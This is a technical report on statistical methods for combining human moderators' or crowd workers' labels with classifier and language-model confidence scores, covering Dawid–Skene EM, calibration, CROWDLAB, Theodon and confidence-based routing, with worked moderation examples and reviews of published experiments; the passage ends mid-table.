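Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.9 and another 1,000 a score of 0.1. Reviewer C flags 73% of the high-scoring posts and 17% of the low-scoring ones. The operator starts from a guess that C flags 70% of violations and 30% of harmless posts, and for now leaves out the priors and keeps the temperature at 1. Step 1 then gives:

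| Model score | C's answer | Posts | Probability of violation | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | flag | 730 | 0.955 | 697 |
| 0.9 | clear | 270 | 0.794 | 214 |
| 0.1 | flag | 170 | 0.206 | 35 |
| 0.1 | clear | 830 | 0.045 | 38 |

That makes 984 expected violations, of which C flagged 732, so the new estimate of C's sensitivity is 0.74. C also flagged 168 of the 1,016 expected harmless posts, a false-alarm rate of 0.17. A second round gives 0.77 and 0.13, and with more rounds the estimates settle at 0.8 and 0.1.

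This works because C's flag rate moves with the model's probability. If C has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, then

0.9s + 0.1f = 0.73 and 0.1s + 0.9f = 0.17,

and the only solution is s = 0.8 and f = 0.1. Nobody had to look up a single post, because the model's probabilities already state what share of each group breaks the rule. A model that gave only bare labels would not supply those shares, and two raters with bare labels do not provide enough information to recover their error rates.

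The scores need to be well spread out because s − f equals the difference between the flag rates divided by the difference between the scores. If sampling error shifts the difference between the flag rates by two points, s − f is off by 2.5 points when the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and by ten points when they are 0.6 and 0.4.

In the experiments, the label-free fit needed more human judgments than the fit with labels, but it also found combinations that beat both the person and the model. The 2.78% error rate for ResNet-164 comes from the fit with labels. The label-free fit still relied on true labels, because the classifier was trained on them and the prior used the classifier's accuracy on its training data.

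### When the model is overconfident

Suppose the true probabilities for posts scored 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.8 and 0.2, and reviewer C still has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. C now flags 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66% of the high-scoring posts and 24% of the low-scoring ones. An operator who assumes the scores are correct solves the same two equations with these rates and gets a sensitivity of 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 0.19, so the model's overconfidence makes C look less accurate than they are.

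The two errors reinforce each other. When the model scores a post at 0.9 and C clears it, the correct probability of a violation is 0.47. With the inflated score, the rule gives 0.67 using C's true error rates and 0.76 using the fitted ones. So the operator removes a post that is more likely than not to be harmless, and also underestimates C's accuracy.

Underconfidence can be easier to notice. If the true probabilities for scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.9 and 0.1, C again flags 73% and 17% of the items with those scores, but the equations now give an impossible false-alarm rate of about −2%. Overconfidence is harder to spot here because the resulting rates, 0.71 and 0.19, are believable for a reviewer.

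The EM fit adjusts the temperature, but data with only these two scores can't determine it. A good reviewer with an overconfident model and a weaker reviewer with a calibrated one produce the same flag rates, so any preference between them comes from the priors. A wider range of scores helps distinguish these cases. Suppose some posts also score 0.99. C should flag 70.7% of them if the model is calibrated and C is the weaker reviewer, or 76.3% if C is the better reviewer and the right temperature is 1.58. This comparison works only if temperature scaling is the right correction and C's error rates are the same at every score.

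Researchers who train classifiers on unreliable labels face much the same problem. They call the labeller's confusion matrix a *transition matrix* and often estimate it from *anchor points*, cases that almost certainly belong to one class. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) shows that if the supposed anchor points are not certain, the estimate is TL instead of the true matrix T, where L describes the real mix of classes at those points. For example, if the operator treated posts with a correct score of 0.9 as certain violations, the estimate of C's sensitivity would be 0.73 instead of 0.8. The paper also notes that if the labeller's error rates vary from case to case, identifying them from unreliable labels alone requires further assumptions.

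de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, address the fragility of relying on single points. Existing estimators first predict how likely the labeller is to give each label in a particular case, and one bad prediction can distort the whole matrix. Their alternative selects a group of cases in which one label is as dominant as possible, then counts how often each label occurs in that group. The guaranteed error has a part that shrinks with more data and a part that depends on how pure the group is.

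A constant multiplies the impurity part. In the two-class case, the constant for the violation class is 2/(s − f), which is 3.3 for reviewer A and 5 for reviewer B. It grows without limit as a reviewer gets closer to guessing, so the guarantee is weakest for the reviewers whose quality is most in doubt.

Overconfidence is also a problem with language models. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' next-word probabilities are generally well calibrated after their initial training on text, but later training to follow instructions makes them significantly less so. An operator who uses an instruction-following model as the classifier therefore can't assume that its scores are calibrated.

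One remedy that needs no labels is to compare the finished model with an earlier version of it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) picks the temperature that brings the finished model's probabilities closest to the earlier version's. It uses only questions on which both versions choose the same answer, because including disagreements drives the temperature too high and leaves the model underconfident. *SupportCal* (2026) argues that discarding every disagreement is too crude and gives each one a graded weight instead. On medical and mathematical questions, this produced lower calibration error than using agreements alone for nearly all the models tested.

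An operator could fix the temperature this way first, then estimate only the reviewer's matrix, which removes the ambiguity between an overconfident model and a weak reviewer. But this depends on the earlier version being calibrated for the task, and good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of good calibration at identifying rule-breaking posts.

### When the person and the model see the same evidence

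Nalisnick and colleagues analyse the rule under the favourable assumption that the person and the model are each calibrated for some grouping of the cases. They prove that the combined probability is correct given the person's label and the model's grouping if the two groupings are conditionally independent given the true answer.

The combination doesn't necessarily preserve the person's calibration. Suppose A is right 95% of the time on easy posts and 65% on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The confusion matrix records the average, 80%, for both, and nobody can tell from a bare "no" which kind of post A was looking at. The rule then gives A too little weight on easy posts and too much on hard ones.

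A better model can make the combined probability less accurate. In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 0.7 to a post that A cleared. If the model has used all the information in the text, exactly 70% of posts with this text break the rule. If A has read only the same text, A's answer adds no information, and the right probability is still 0.7. The combining rule lowers it to 0.37 because it counts the same evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this double counting makes the result wrong whenever the model's probabilities are exactly right given the shared evidence and the person's label is informative by itself.

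They therefore predicted that the best-calibrated model would give the best combination when the person has separate information, but not when the person and the model see the same evidence. They tested the same-evidence case with human labels from ImageNet-16H, rescaling one classifier's probabilities at many temperatures. The most accurate combination used a version whose confidence was off by 22 percentage points on average, and at least three better-calibrated versions combined less well. Kerrigan and colleagues had found that calibrated probabilities usually work better than raw ones. Both results can hold because the best temperature for the combination can differ from the best one for the model alone.

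To vary the evidence available to the person, Nalisnick and colleagues used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, with other classifiers standing in for the person. The best-calibrated image classifier gave the best combination when the stand-in was given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but not when it was also given the image. They then added random errors or a bias towards one diagnosis to the stand-ins' labels, and the prediction held in 55 of 56 comparisons. However, real doctors' errors may depend on the image in a different way from the stand-ins' errors.

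A reviewer on the platform who knows the local slang or can see a user's earlier posts therefore complements the classifier better than an equally accurate reviewer who reads only the text the classifier received. If the reviewer and classifier rely on the same evidence, an operator with some labelled posts can choose the temperature that makes the combination most accurate. An operator using the label-free fit cannot choose it this way, because that fit needs calibrated scores to estimate the reviewer's error rates.

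## Inferring answers and reliabilities from many raters and a classifier

The label-free fit for one reviewer needed a classifier with trustworthy probabilities. With three or more raters, an operator doesn't need those probabilities, because the pattern of agreement among the raters gives information about each one's accuracy. Dawid and Skene's model, proposed for patient records, uses this pattern to estimate every answer and every rater's confusion matrix together.

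### The Dawid–Skene model

Each case has one true class, and class k makes up a share p_k of all cases. When the truth is k, rater r answers l with probability φ_r(l | k), an entry in that rater's confusion matrix. Given the true class, the raters err independently. If l_ir is rater r's answer on case i, the probability of all the answers together is

L = Π_i Σ_k p_k Π_r φ_r(l_ir | k).

The sum runs over every possible class because the true class is unknown. Fitting the model means finding the shares and confusion matrices that maximize L. If a rater skips a case, the product for that case leaves out that rater. The user's guide to Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, describes this extension as relatively straightforward.

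No formula gives the best values directly, so the EM algorithm approaches them in rounds:

1. **Start.** Treat the majority vote as the true answer to every case and count each rater's errors against it.
2. **E-step.** Compute the probability that case i belongs to class k, w_ik = p_k Π_r φ_r(l_ir | k) / Σ_c p_c Π_r φ_r(l_ir | c).
3. **M-step.** Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and re-estimate each rater's confusion matrix from the cases that rater judged, just as in the one-person fit. The new p_k is the average of w_ik.
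4. **Stop** when the logarithm of L rises by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose A and B flag a post and the classifier clears it, the current estimates are the true accuracies of 80%, 70% and 90%, and half of all posts break the rule. The joint probability of these answers and a violation is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028, and that of these answers and a harmless post is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.027, so the probability of a violation given the answers is 0.028/0.055, or 51%. The next M-step counts this post as 0.51 of a violation and 0.49 of a harmless post. If 20% of posts break the rule, as on the real platform, the same three answers give a probability of only 21%.

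An operator who knows none of these figures starts from the vote. If the 1,000 posts follow the expected frequencies exactly, the vote marks 259 of them as violations, and the estimates develop like this:

| | Share of violations | A: sensitivity / specificity | B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted against the majority vote | 26% | 83% / 86% | 79% / 76% | 79% / 92% |
| After four rounds | 24% | 78% / 82% | 68% / 71% | 79% / 91% |
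| True values | 20% | 80% / 80% | 70% / 70% | 90% / 90% |

At first B looks as good at catching violations as the classifier, because B's own vote helped to decide what counted as a violation. The answers improve quickly. By the third E-step, posts that only A and B flagged have fallen below a 50% probability of being violations, and accuracy has risen from the majority vote's 90.2% to 93.4%, which matches the best weighted vote with every rate known. The error rate estimates take much longer to improve. After four rounds, the classifier's estimated sensitivity is still 11 points too low and rises by less than a point per round, although it eventually reaches 90%. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". An operator who wants to judge the raters as well as the posts should therefore set a strict stopping threshold.

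### Starting points and false certainty

Each round raises L or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can still stop at values that don't maximize L. Suppose the operator starts by giving every entry in every matrix the same value. The E-step then returns the same probability for every post, and the M-step estimates that A flags 32% of violations and 32% of harmless posts. Further rounds change nothing, although other values would give a higher L. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011) identify this as a saddle point.

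Starting from the assumption that the raters are usually wrong leads to a mirror-image solution, in which 80% of posts break the rule and A is right 20% of the time. This solution fits the answers exactly as well as the true one. Starting from the majority vote avoids both problems if most raters are better than chance. This report later considers whether agreement can identify accuracy at all.

Zhao and colleagues also doubt some of the original results. Five anaesthetists had sorted 45 patients into four categories, with one of them rating every patient three times. Of the seven ratings for patient 36, four were category 3 and three were category 4, yet the fitted model put the probability of category 4 at 100%. The anaesthetists had all agreed on category 4 for only one patient, so there was little evidence about how each of them rates such patients. The model had 60 free error rates to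 estimate from 45 patients, so some estimates were bound to be poor, and small errors in them can produce near-certainty when the estimates are multiplied together.

Their alternative gives patient 36 a 73% probability of category 3. Its E-step averages the probabilities implied by each rater's answer, whereas Dawid and Skene multiply the evidence, so its probabilities are less extreme by construction. Nobody knows this patient's true category, so we can't tell from this case whether the less extreme probability is better.

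The basic model often improves on a majority vote, even with many classes. In *Label Curation Using Agentic AI*, Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues (2026) applied it to labels from three to seven AI models on four image and video datasets, starting every rater at the same assumed accuracy. The fitted answers were more accurate than a majority vote on all four datasets, by 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points. One of the larger gains, from 85.8% to 91.5%, was on bird photographs, where they had added an artificial rater that was right 60% of the time. The basic model could give this rater less weight than the others, which a majority vote cannot do.

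### Adding the classifier as one more rater

The running example already treats the classifier this way, with its own confusion matrix that the algorithm estimates like any other. This doesn't require calibrated probabilities but, like a vote, it ignores how confident the classifier is. It also extends the assumption of conditional independence to the classifier and the reviewers, which is doubtful if the classifier was trained on the reviewers' labels.

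Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, tested this arrangement on CIFAR-10H, the small photographs with labels from online workers. To make the task harder, they kept the least accurate workers and added better ones only until every image had at least one label. They trained two classifiers on the workers' majority votes, and used various methods to find the majority labels most likely to be wrong. The table shows the *lift* for the 500 labels that each method trusted least, meaning how many times more often wrong labels occurred there than in a random sample:

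| Method | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene without the classifier | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Dawid–Skene with the classifier as a rater | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Dawid–Skene with the classifier as a prior | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| Classifier alone | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| CROWDLAB | 11.8 | 13.8 |

Goh and colleagues write that adding the classifier as a rater improves Dawid–Skene, but on this measure it made the results worse, especially with the weaker classifier. Double counting is a likely reason. A classifier trained on the workers' votes tends to agree with them, and Dawid–Skene treats that agreement as independent confirmation.

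### Using the classifier's score as context

In the third row of the table, the prior is the classifier's probability for each image, which replaces the overall share p_k in the E-step. This keeps the classifier's confidence, but it requires calibrated probabilities and still assumes that each rater's error rates are the same on every case.

Theodon, the system that Nguyen and colleagues built at Meta, drops both requirements. It estimates three kinds of curve over the classifier's score s: the share of posts at that score that break the rule, π(s), and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity at that score. The odds of a violation start at π(s) / (1 − π(s)). A flag from reviewer a multiplies them by

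sensitivity_a(s) / (1 − specificity_a(s)),

and a clearance multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity_a(s)) / specificity_a(s). The score never counts as a vote. The model learns what a score of 0.7 means from the labels that reviewers give to posts with similar scores, so it calibrates the classifier in the process.

Suppose that 70% of posts scored around 0.7 break the rule, and that A is right on only 65% of these posts because they are hard. If A labels one harmless, "violation" gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245 and "harmless" gets 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.195) = 0.56. With A's average accuracy of 80%, it would have been 0.37 and the post would have stayed up.

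The curves come from *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over functions. They favour smooth curves without prescribing a shape. The settings in Theodon favour a length scale of about 0.1. With a length scale of 0.1, the heights of a curve before conversion to probabilities have a correlation of 0.61 at scores of 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.01 at scores of 0.5 and 0.8. Where labels are scarce, the estimates move towards the prior assumption that sensitivity and specificity are around 80%.

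Theodon also needs a weaker form of conditional independence, which applies only among posts with the same true answer and the same score. If A and B both struggle with posts scored near 0.5, their errors will coincide more often than the basic model allows. Theodon can account for this, but not for a shared difficulty that the score doesn't reflect.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested Theodon on simulated data, with score distributions and violation rates taken from two applications at Meta. Theodon and a simpler model that uses logistic curves recovered the reviewers' accuracy better than models with fixed error rates, and Theodon's uncertainty estimates were more reliable than the simpler model's. However, the simulation drew the reviewers' accuracy curves from Gaussian processes, the family that Theodon assumes, which gave Theodon an advantage.

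The public datasets are a fairer test. One contains 4,999 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and the other 700 song clips in ten genres, which the researchers turned into ten yes-or-no tasks. The measure is *AUC-PR*, the area under the precision–recall curve. It is 1 for a method that ranks every true positive above every true negative. With up to three crowd labels per item, the results were:

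| Method | Sentences | Songs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score alone | 0.921 | 0.725 |
| Majority vote | 0.893 | 0.714 |
| Dawid–Skene, Bayesian version without the score | 0.928 | 0.772 |
| Snorkel, with the score as a yes-or-no rater | 0.944 | 0.781 |
| Only the share of positives varies with the score (Gaussian process) | 0.960 | 0.851 |
| Share and rater accuracy vary (logistic curves) | 0.964 | 0.828 |
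| Theodon | 0.965 | 0.862 |

The paper reports a gain of 1–4% over the best earlier methods, but this depends heavily on the comparison. Theodon beats the version of Dawid–Skene it was compared with by 3.7 points on sentences and 9 points on songs. Most of that gain comes from letting the share of positives vary with the score. Letting rater accuracy vary as well adds only 0.5 points on sentences and 1.1 on songs over the Gaussian-process model that keeps it fixed, and both differences are within one standard deviation. On the small song dataset, the simpler model was also slightly better calibrated.

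The curves also show where a particular rater goes wrong. For the worker with the most labels in the sentence data, sensitivity rose and specificity fell as the classifier's score rose. So this worker was more likely to answer "positive" when the score was higher, whatever the true answer. If the worker's errors had been conditionally independent of the score, both curves would have been flat.

### Training the classifier on the raters' own consensus

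Theodon uses the score of an existing classifier, but CROWDLAB, the method that did best in the lift table, can start without a classifier. Goh and colleagues take a majority vote on every case, train a classifier on the results, and use its predictions to correct the vote. To stop the classifier from memorising labels, they split the cases into five parts and predict each part with a copy trained on the other four.

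CROWDLAB then averages the classifier's probabilities with the raters' answers:

p = (w_M p_M + Σ_j w_j p_j) / (w_M + Σ_j w_j).

Here p_M is the classifier's probability for a class. Each rater's label also becomes a probability, p_j, which is P for the class the rater chose, with the remaining 1 − P spread evenly over the other classes. P is the average rate at which raters match the majority vote, and is the same for every rater. Only cases with more than one label count towards P, since a lone rater's label is always the majority vote.

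The weights measure how much better each source does than a trivial guess. Let G be the share of majority votes that one would match by always giving the most common label, s_j the rate at which rater j agrees with the other raters, and A_M the classifier's rate of agreement with the majority vote. Then

w_j = 1 − (1 − s_j) / (1 − G),

and w_M has the same form with A_M in place of s_j, multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per case.

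Suppose G is 50%, A agrees with other reviewers 80% of the time and B 70%, the classifier matches the vote on 85% of posts, and posts have four labels on average. The weights are then 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 1.4 for the classifier. If P is 0.85 and the classifier gives a post a 0.2 probability of violation, flags from A and B raise this to 0.47, which is not quite enough to remove the post. Two more flags from reviewers with weights of 0.5 each would raise it to 0.58.

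When sources agree, averaging their probabilities gives a less confident result than multiplying them. If three sources each give a probability of 0.9 to one of two equally common classes, the average is 0.9, whereas multiplying under the assumption of independence gives about 0.999. Averaging helps when the sources share errors but wastes information when they don't.

The formula can give reviewers misleading weights when one answer is much more common than the other. Reviewers A and B agree on 62% of the platform's 1,000 posts. If ties count as "harmless", always answering "harmless" would match their vote on 84% of the posts. The formula then gives both reviewers a weight of −1.4, so a flag from either would count as evidence that the post is harmless. This problem doesn't arise in Goh and colleagues' test, where the images came from ten equally common classes.

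A deeper limitation is that none of these quantities is measured against the true answers. The classifier learns from the raters' votes, and its weight depends on how well it reproduces them. This approach works when the raters' mistakes are random. If three reviewers each independently miss a recognisable kind of violation 20% of the time, their majority vote misses it about 10% of the time. A good classifier trained on those votes gives such posts a probability of about 0.9 of being violations, so it flags all of them, including the ones the vote missed.

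Shared bias has the opposite effect. Suppose a word is an insult in most places but friendly in one community, and each reviewer wrongly flags 90% of the harmless posts that contain it. Even if the reviewers' errors on these posts are independent, the majority wrongly flags 97% of them. The classifier learns to give these posts a probability of about 0.97, and gets a high weight because it matches the vote. A reviewer who knows the community and clears the posts loses weight for disagreeing. Predicting each post with a copy of the classifier that wasn't trained on it doesn't help, because the posts used to train that copy are mislabeled in the same way.

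The CIFAR-10H test provides little evidence about this danger because the classifiers had mostly correct labels to learn from. The highest lift was about 25, which is possible only if no more than 4% of the majority labels were wrong. Even so, the stronger classifier's probabilities alone found more errors than CROWDLAB among the 100 least trusted labels, with a lift of 21.9 against 20.9.

### Building on a consensus in place of ground truth

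*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) uses CROWDLAB's consensus as the training target for another model, which takes an image and a person's label and predicts the right answer. It is meant for people who contributed nothing to the training data. L2CU groups the original annotators by the kinds of mistakes they make, measured against the consensus, and trains a separate model for each group. A new person labels a small set of images, which determines their group and therefore their model.

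Combining the new people's labels with the image model's predictions raised average accuracy from 94.0% to 99.3% on CIFAR-10H and from 66.2% to 87.8% on a set of clothing images. Part of the gain came from the image model, which was right on 97.1% of the CIFAR-10H cases by itself. But the combination was more accurate than either the people or the model alone. It also beat the best competing method, which reached 98.9%.

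These figures cover only the 2,022 of 2,571 CIFAR-10H annotators whom the image model outperformed on the small test set. The method rejects the others because it can make a near-perfect expert's labels less accurate. When the researchers skipped this check, the accuracy of one pathologist's labels fell from 99.6% to 99.3%.

The new people's answers were also partly simulated. Pitawela and colleagues estimated a confusion matrix for each person and drew labels from it, so a simulated person was as likely to misjudge a clear photograph as a blurred one of the same class. Real people and image models tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the gain would probably be smaller with real answers. The method still needs correct answers for the small set that each new person labels (200 images for CIFAR-10) and for the final test.

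### Choosing whom to ask

The methods so far combine labels the raters have already given. An operator who pays for each answer also has to decide whom to ask. PLACO, a framework by Mallela and colleagues, chooses the raters separately for each case, then combines their labels with the model's probabilities using the several-person rule described earlier.

Before asking anyone, PLACO predicts each person's most likely label h from the model's probabilities and the person's matrix. It then gives each person a value for each possible answer j. Let a be the person's accuracy on their worst class and t = φ(h | j) + 2a. The value is

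V = (t − 1) / (2 − t),

with a tiny positive number in place of V when t is 1 or less, and a billion when t is 2 or more. Anyone whose overall accuracy is below 50% also gets the tiny number. PLACO picks the answer j for which the product of everyone's values is highest, then asks everyone whose value for that answer exceeds 1. If nobody qualifies, it asks the person with the highest value.

This procedure would save the platform nothing. If the model gives a post a 0.7 probability of violation, the predicted label is "flag" for both reviewers. A's t is 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4 and B's is 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1, so both get the maximum value and the operator pays for both answers. The result is the same at a probability of 0.99, when neither answer could change the decision. Because A and B get the same value, the operator also can't use it to choose between them if the budget covers only one.

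The procedure had more room to save money in Mallela and colleagues' experiments, which simulated groups of 5 to 15 people with accuracies from 30% to 90%. Leaving out the least accurate people reduced costs without losing much information. On two image datasets, PLACO was about as accurate as a method that has everybody's answers before choosing, at a much lower cost. A version with a strict budget cost even less but was less accurate. PLACO predicted people's labels correctly only 25% to 35% of the time, which suggests that much of its overall accuracy came from knowing how accurate each person was. The simulated people also made errors independently of one another, as the combining rule assumes.

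### Combining human rankings with model scores

Sometimes the right answer is an amount, such as the severity of a violation or the difficulty of a text. People's ratings of amounts are hard to combine because one person's 6 may be another's 8, but people can often say reliably which of two items ranks higher. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the ranking of items from people and the scale from a model.

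The first stage turns pairwise comparisons into a single ranking. It assumes that person u places item i above item j with probability

F(γ_u (s_i − s_j)),

where s_i and s_j are the items' hidden scores, F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and γ_u is the person's reliability. With a logistic curve and items one point apart, someone with a reliability of 2 orders them correctly 88% of the time, and someone with a reliability of 0.5 only 62% of the time. The procedure alternates between improving the scores and the reliabilities, much as Dawid–Skene alternates between answers and error rates. It then keeps only the order of the scores.

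The second stage uses *isotonic regression* to make the model's scores fit this order while changing them as little as possible, in total squared distance. Wherever neighbouring scores are in the wrong order, it replaces them with their average, and continues until no score is lower than the one before it. Suppose reviewers rank five posts from mildest to most severe, and the model gives them severity scores of 20, 50, 40, 30 and 80. The middle three are in the wrong order, so each becomes 40, giving 20, 40, 40, 40 and 80. If the true severities are 10, 30, 40, 50 and 90, the total squared error falls from 1,000 to 400.

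Xie and colleagues call this step calibration, but it doesn't match probabilities to frequencies. It also can't correct a general tendency to score too high, because averaging neighbours doesn't change the overall mean. If a model scores every post 20 points too high but in the right order, this step leaves its scores as they were.

They prove that if the human ranking is entirely correct and the model's scores violate it somewhere, the adjusted scores are closer to the truth than the model's own. An entirely correct ranking is hard to get for a long list. A set of 490 documents contains 119,805 pairs, and the guarantee no longer holds if the ranking puts even one pair in the wrong order, although the adjustment may still help.

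Their first test used 490 such documents with known reading levels and 12,728 comparisons by 624 people. The model had learned from some of the true levels with noise added. With one reliability-weighted ranking method, the mean squared error was 8.66 for the people's scores, 29.00 for the model and 8.12 for the combination. But with a simpler method that treats everyone as equally reliable, combining the people's scores with the model raised the error from 7.76 to 8.10.

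The second test was to count the dots in 30 images. The program received damaged images, while 300 people supplied the comparisons. Combining the two reduced the program's mean squared error from 11.75 to 9.59. Adjusting the program's counts with people's rankings also ordered the images better than adjusting them with people's numerical estimates. The test favoured the combination because the people had information that the program lacked.

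As Xie and colleagues introduced more reversed judgments into the ranking, accuracy fell gradually up to about 400 reversals, but beyond about 500 every item received nearly the same score. If the ranking mostly contradicts the model's scores, almost every neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and the second stage averages them all together.

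## Choosing the person's or the model's answer by confidence

The rule that combines a person's label with a model's probability needs a human judgment on every case. An operator can save most of that work with *confidence-based routing*, which keeps the model's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise asks a person for the answer. Machine-learning researchers also study such schemes under the name *learning to defer*.

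Only one answer counts in each case, so routing doesn't require raters to err independently. It does require people to be right more often than the model on the cases they receive. The change in accuracy is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the model's accuracy on those cases).

Suppose the platform's classifier is 95% confident on 800 of its 1,000 posts and 70% confident on the other 200, and these confidences match its accuracy. It is right on 760 + 140 = 900 posts. If reviewer A is right on 80% of both groups, sending A the 200 uncertain posts gives 160 right answers instead of 140, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. But posts that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. If A is right on only 65% of the uncertain posts and about 84% of the rest, A's overall accuracy is still 80%, but sending A the uncertain posts lowers the combined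 accuracy to 89%. The operator therefore can't tell from the classifier's and A's overall accuracies whether sending A the uncertain posts will help.

### Where to put the threshold

If A is right 80% of the time on every type of post and the classifier's confidence is calibrated, the best threshold is 0.8. The Bayesian rule for one person and one model also switches from the person's answer to the model's at 80% confidence, so it gives the same answers here. Routing gets those answers with 200 human judgments instead of 1,000. The two methods can differ when there are more than two possible answers, or when A is better at recognising violations than harmless posts.

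Nalisnick and colleagues give the general rule for the fewest errors. The router should send case x to the person when

P(h = y | x) > max_y P(y | x).

The left side is the chance that the person's answer h is right on this case, and the right side is the probability of the most likely answer given the model's input. A fixed threshold replaces the left side with a constant. This does no harm as long as people are better than the model everywhere below the threshold and worse everywhere above it.

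They also prove that a router achieves the lowest possible error rate only if it can separate the cases where the person is better from all the others. This becomes harder as the person's expertise becomes more specialised. At the extreme, the router would need so much information about the person's judgments that the person would no longer be needed.

### Measuring a model's confidence

A classifier produces a probability, but the confidence of a language model that writes out its answer has to be measured another way. One option is to run the model many times on the same case and take the share of runs that give the most common answer (often called *self-consistency*). Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a model 50 times per case and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left 33 on average. If 20 of 33 runs give the same answer, the confidence is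 0.61. The other common option is to ask the model how sure it is.

Self-consistency shows only how reliably a model repeats its answer. A model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer in all 33 runs and score 100%. Self-reported confidence can be just as misleading. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models using the *Brier score*, which is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their confidence correctly.

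*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency with self-reported confidence on 50 graduate-level science questions. Self-consistency correlated more strongly with correctness (rank correlation 0.31 against 0.21), but self-reports were better for deciding which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, neither difference is strong evidence that one measure is better. The study found that no measure tested was reliable enough by itself to decide when a model should abstain.

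An operator with labelled cases can calibrate either measure by isotonic regression, which replaces each raw confidence with the share of right answers among cases of similar confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues did this for the self-reported confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 18.2 to 7.7 percentage points.

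Calibration can't help a router if the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, for example because the model gives the same confidence on every case. The usual measure of separation is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Isotonic regression keeps the cases in the same order, apart from creating ties, so it barely changes AUROC. Isotonic regression is useful mainly when the operator wants to compare the model's confidence with something else, such as a person's accuracy.

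*System Switch* (2026) shows how separation affects routing when a fast model passes its least confident decisions to a slower one. It compares this with passing on the same number of decisions at random. Over 18 combinations of fast model and answer order, the advantage of routing by confidence over random routing had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the fast model's AUROC. Routing by confidence was no better than random for two fast models, which were the most accurate of those without special training. A specially trained fast model was more accurate than the slow one, and passing on its decisions never raised accuracy above what it achieved alone.

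### A gain on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The people were crowd workers, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote, which is still below the AI.)

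The researchers kept the AI's answer when its self-consistency was above 0.62 and used the human vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, or 14.6%, to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. This raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8), from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct answers. At 5.5 ratings each, the 280 sentences need about 1,500 ratings, compared with 10,500 for the whole set.

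Routing worked here because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Majority voting helped too. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. With one such rater per sentence instead of a majority vote, the gain would have been about 1.0 point.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best values on the same 1,918 sentences that produced the 89.3%. They call the lack of a separate set for this choice a key limitation. The 89.3% is therefore probably a little too high, though tuning a single number leaves limited room for overfitting, and a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. When more practised raters judged the sentences again, the same threshold gave 90.3%. This is only a partial check, because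 the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same.

Jain and colleagues also tried giving people the AI's search results and selected quotations without its verdict. With this help, the human majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they were individually less accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

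The human ratings were then no longer fully independent, because people worked from evidence the AI had chosen. Routing can still work in this case, since it uses only one answer per case and so can't count the shared evidence twice.

Some of the two-point improvement may also come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In the last round, with experienced raters, routing reached 90.5% with the AI's evidence and 90.3% without it.

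### Almost no gain on more varied questions

Xu and colleagues tried routing on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering academic knowledge, reasoning, long documents, web research and the detection of deceptive behaviour in AI transcripts. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three crowd workers answered it separately. The researchers left out one source, on which the model was right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining questions to fit the calibration and the thresholds and tested them on the other 952.

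| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
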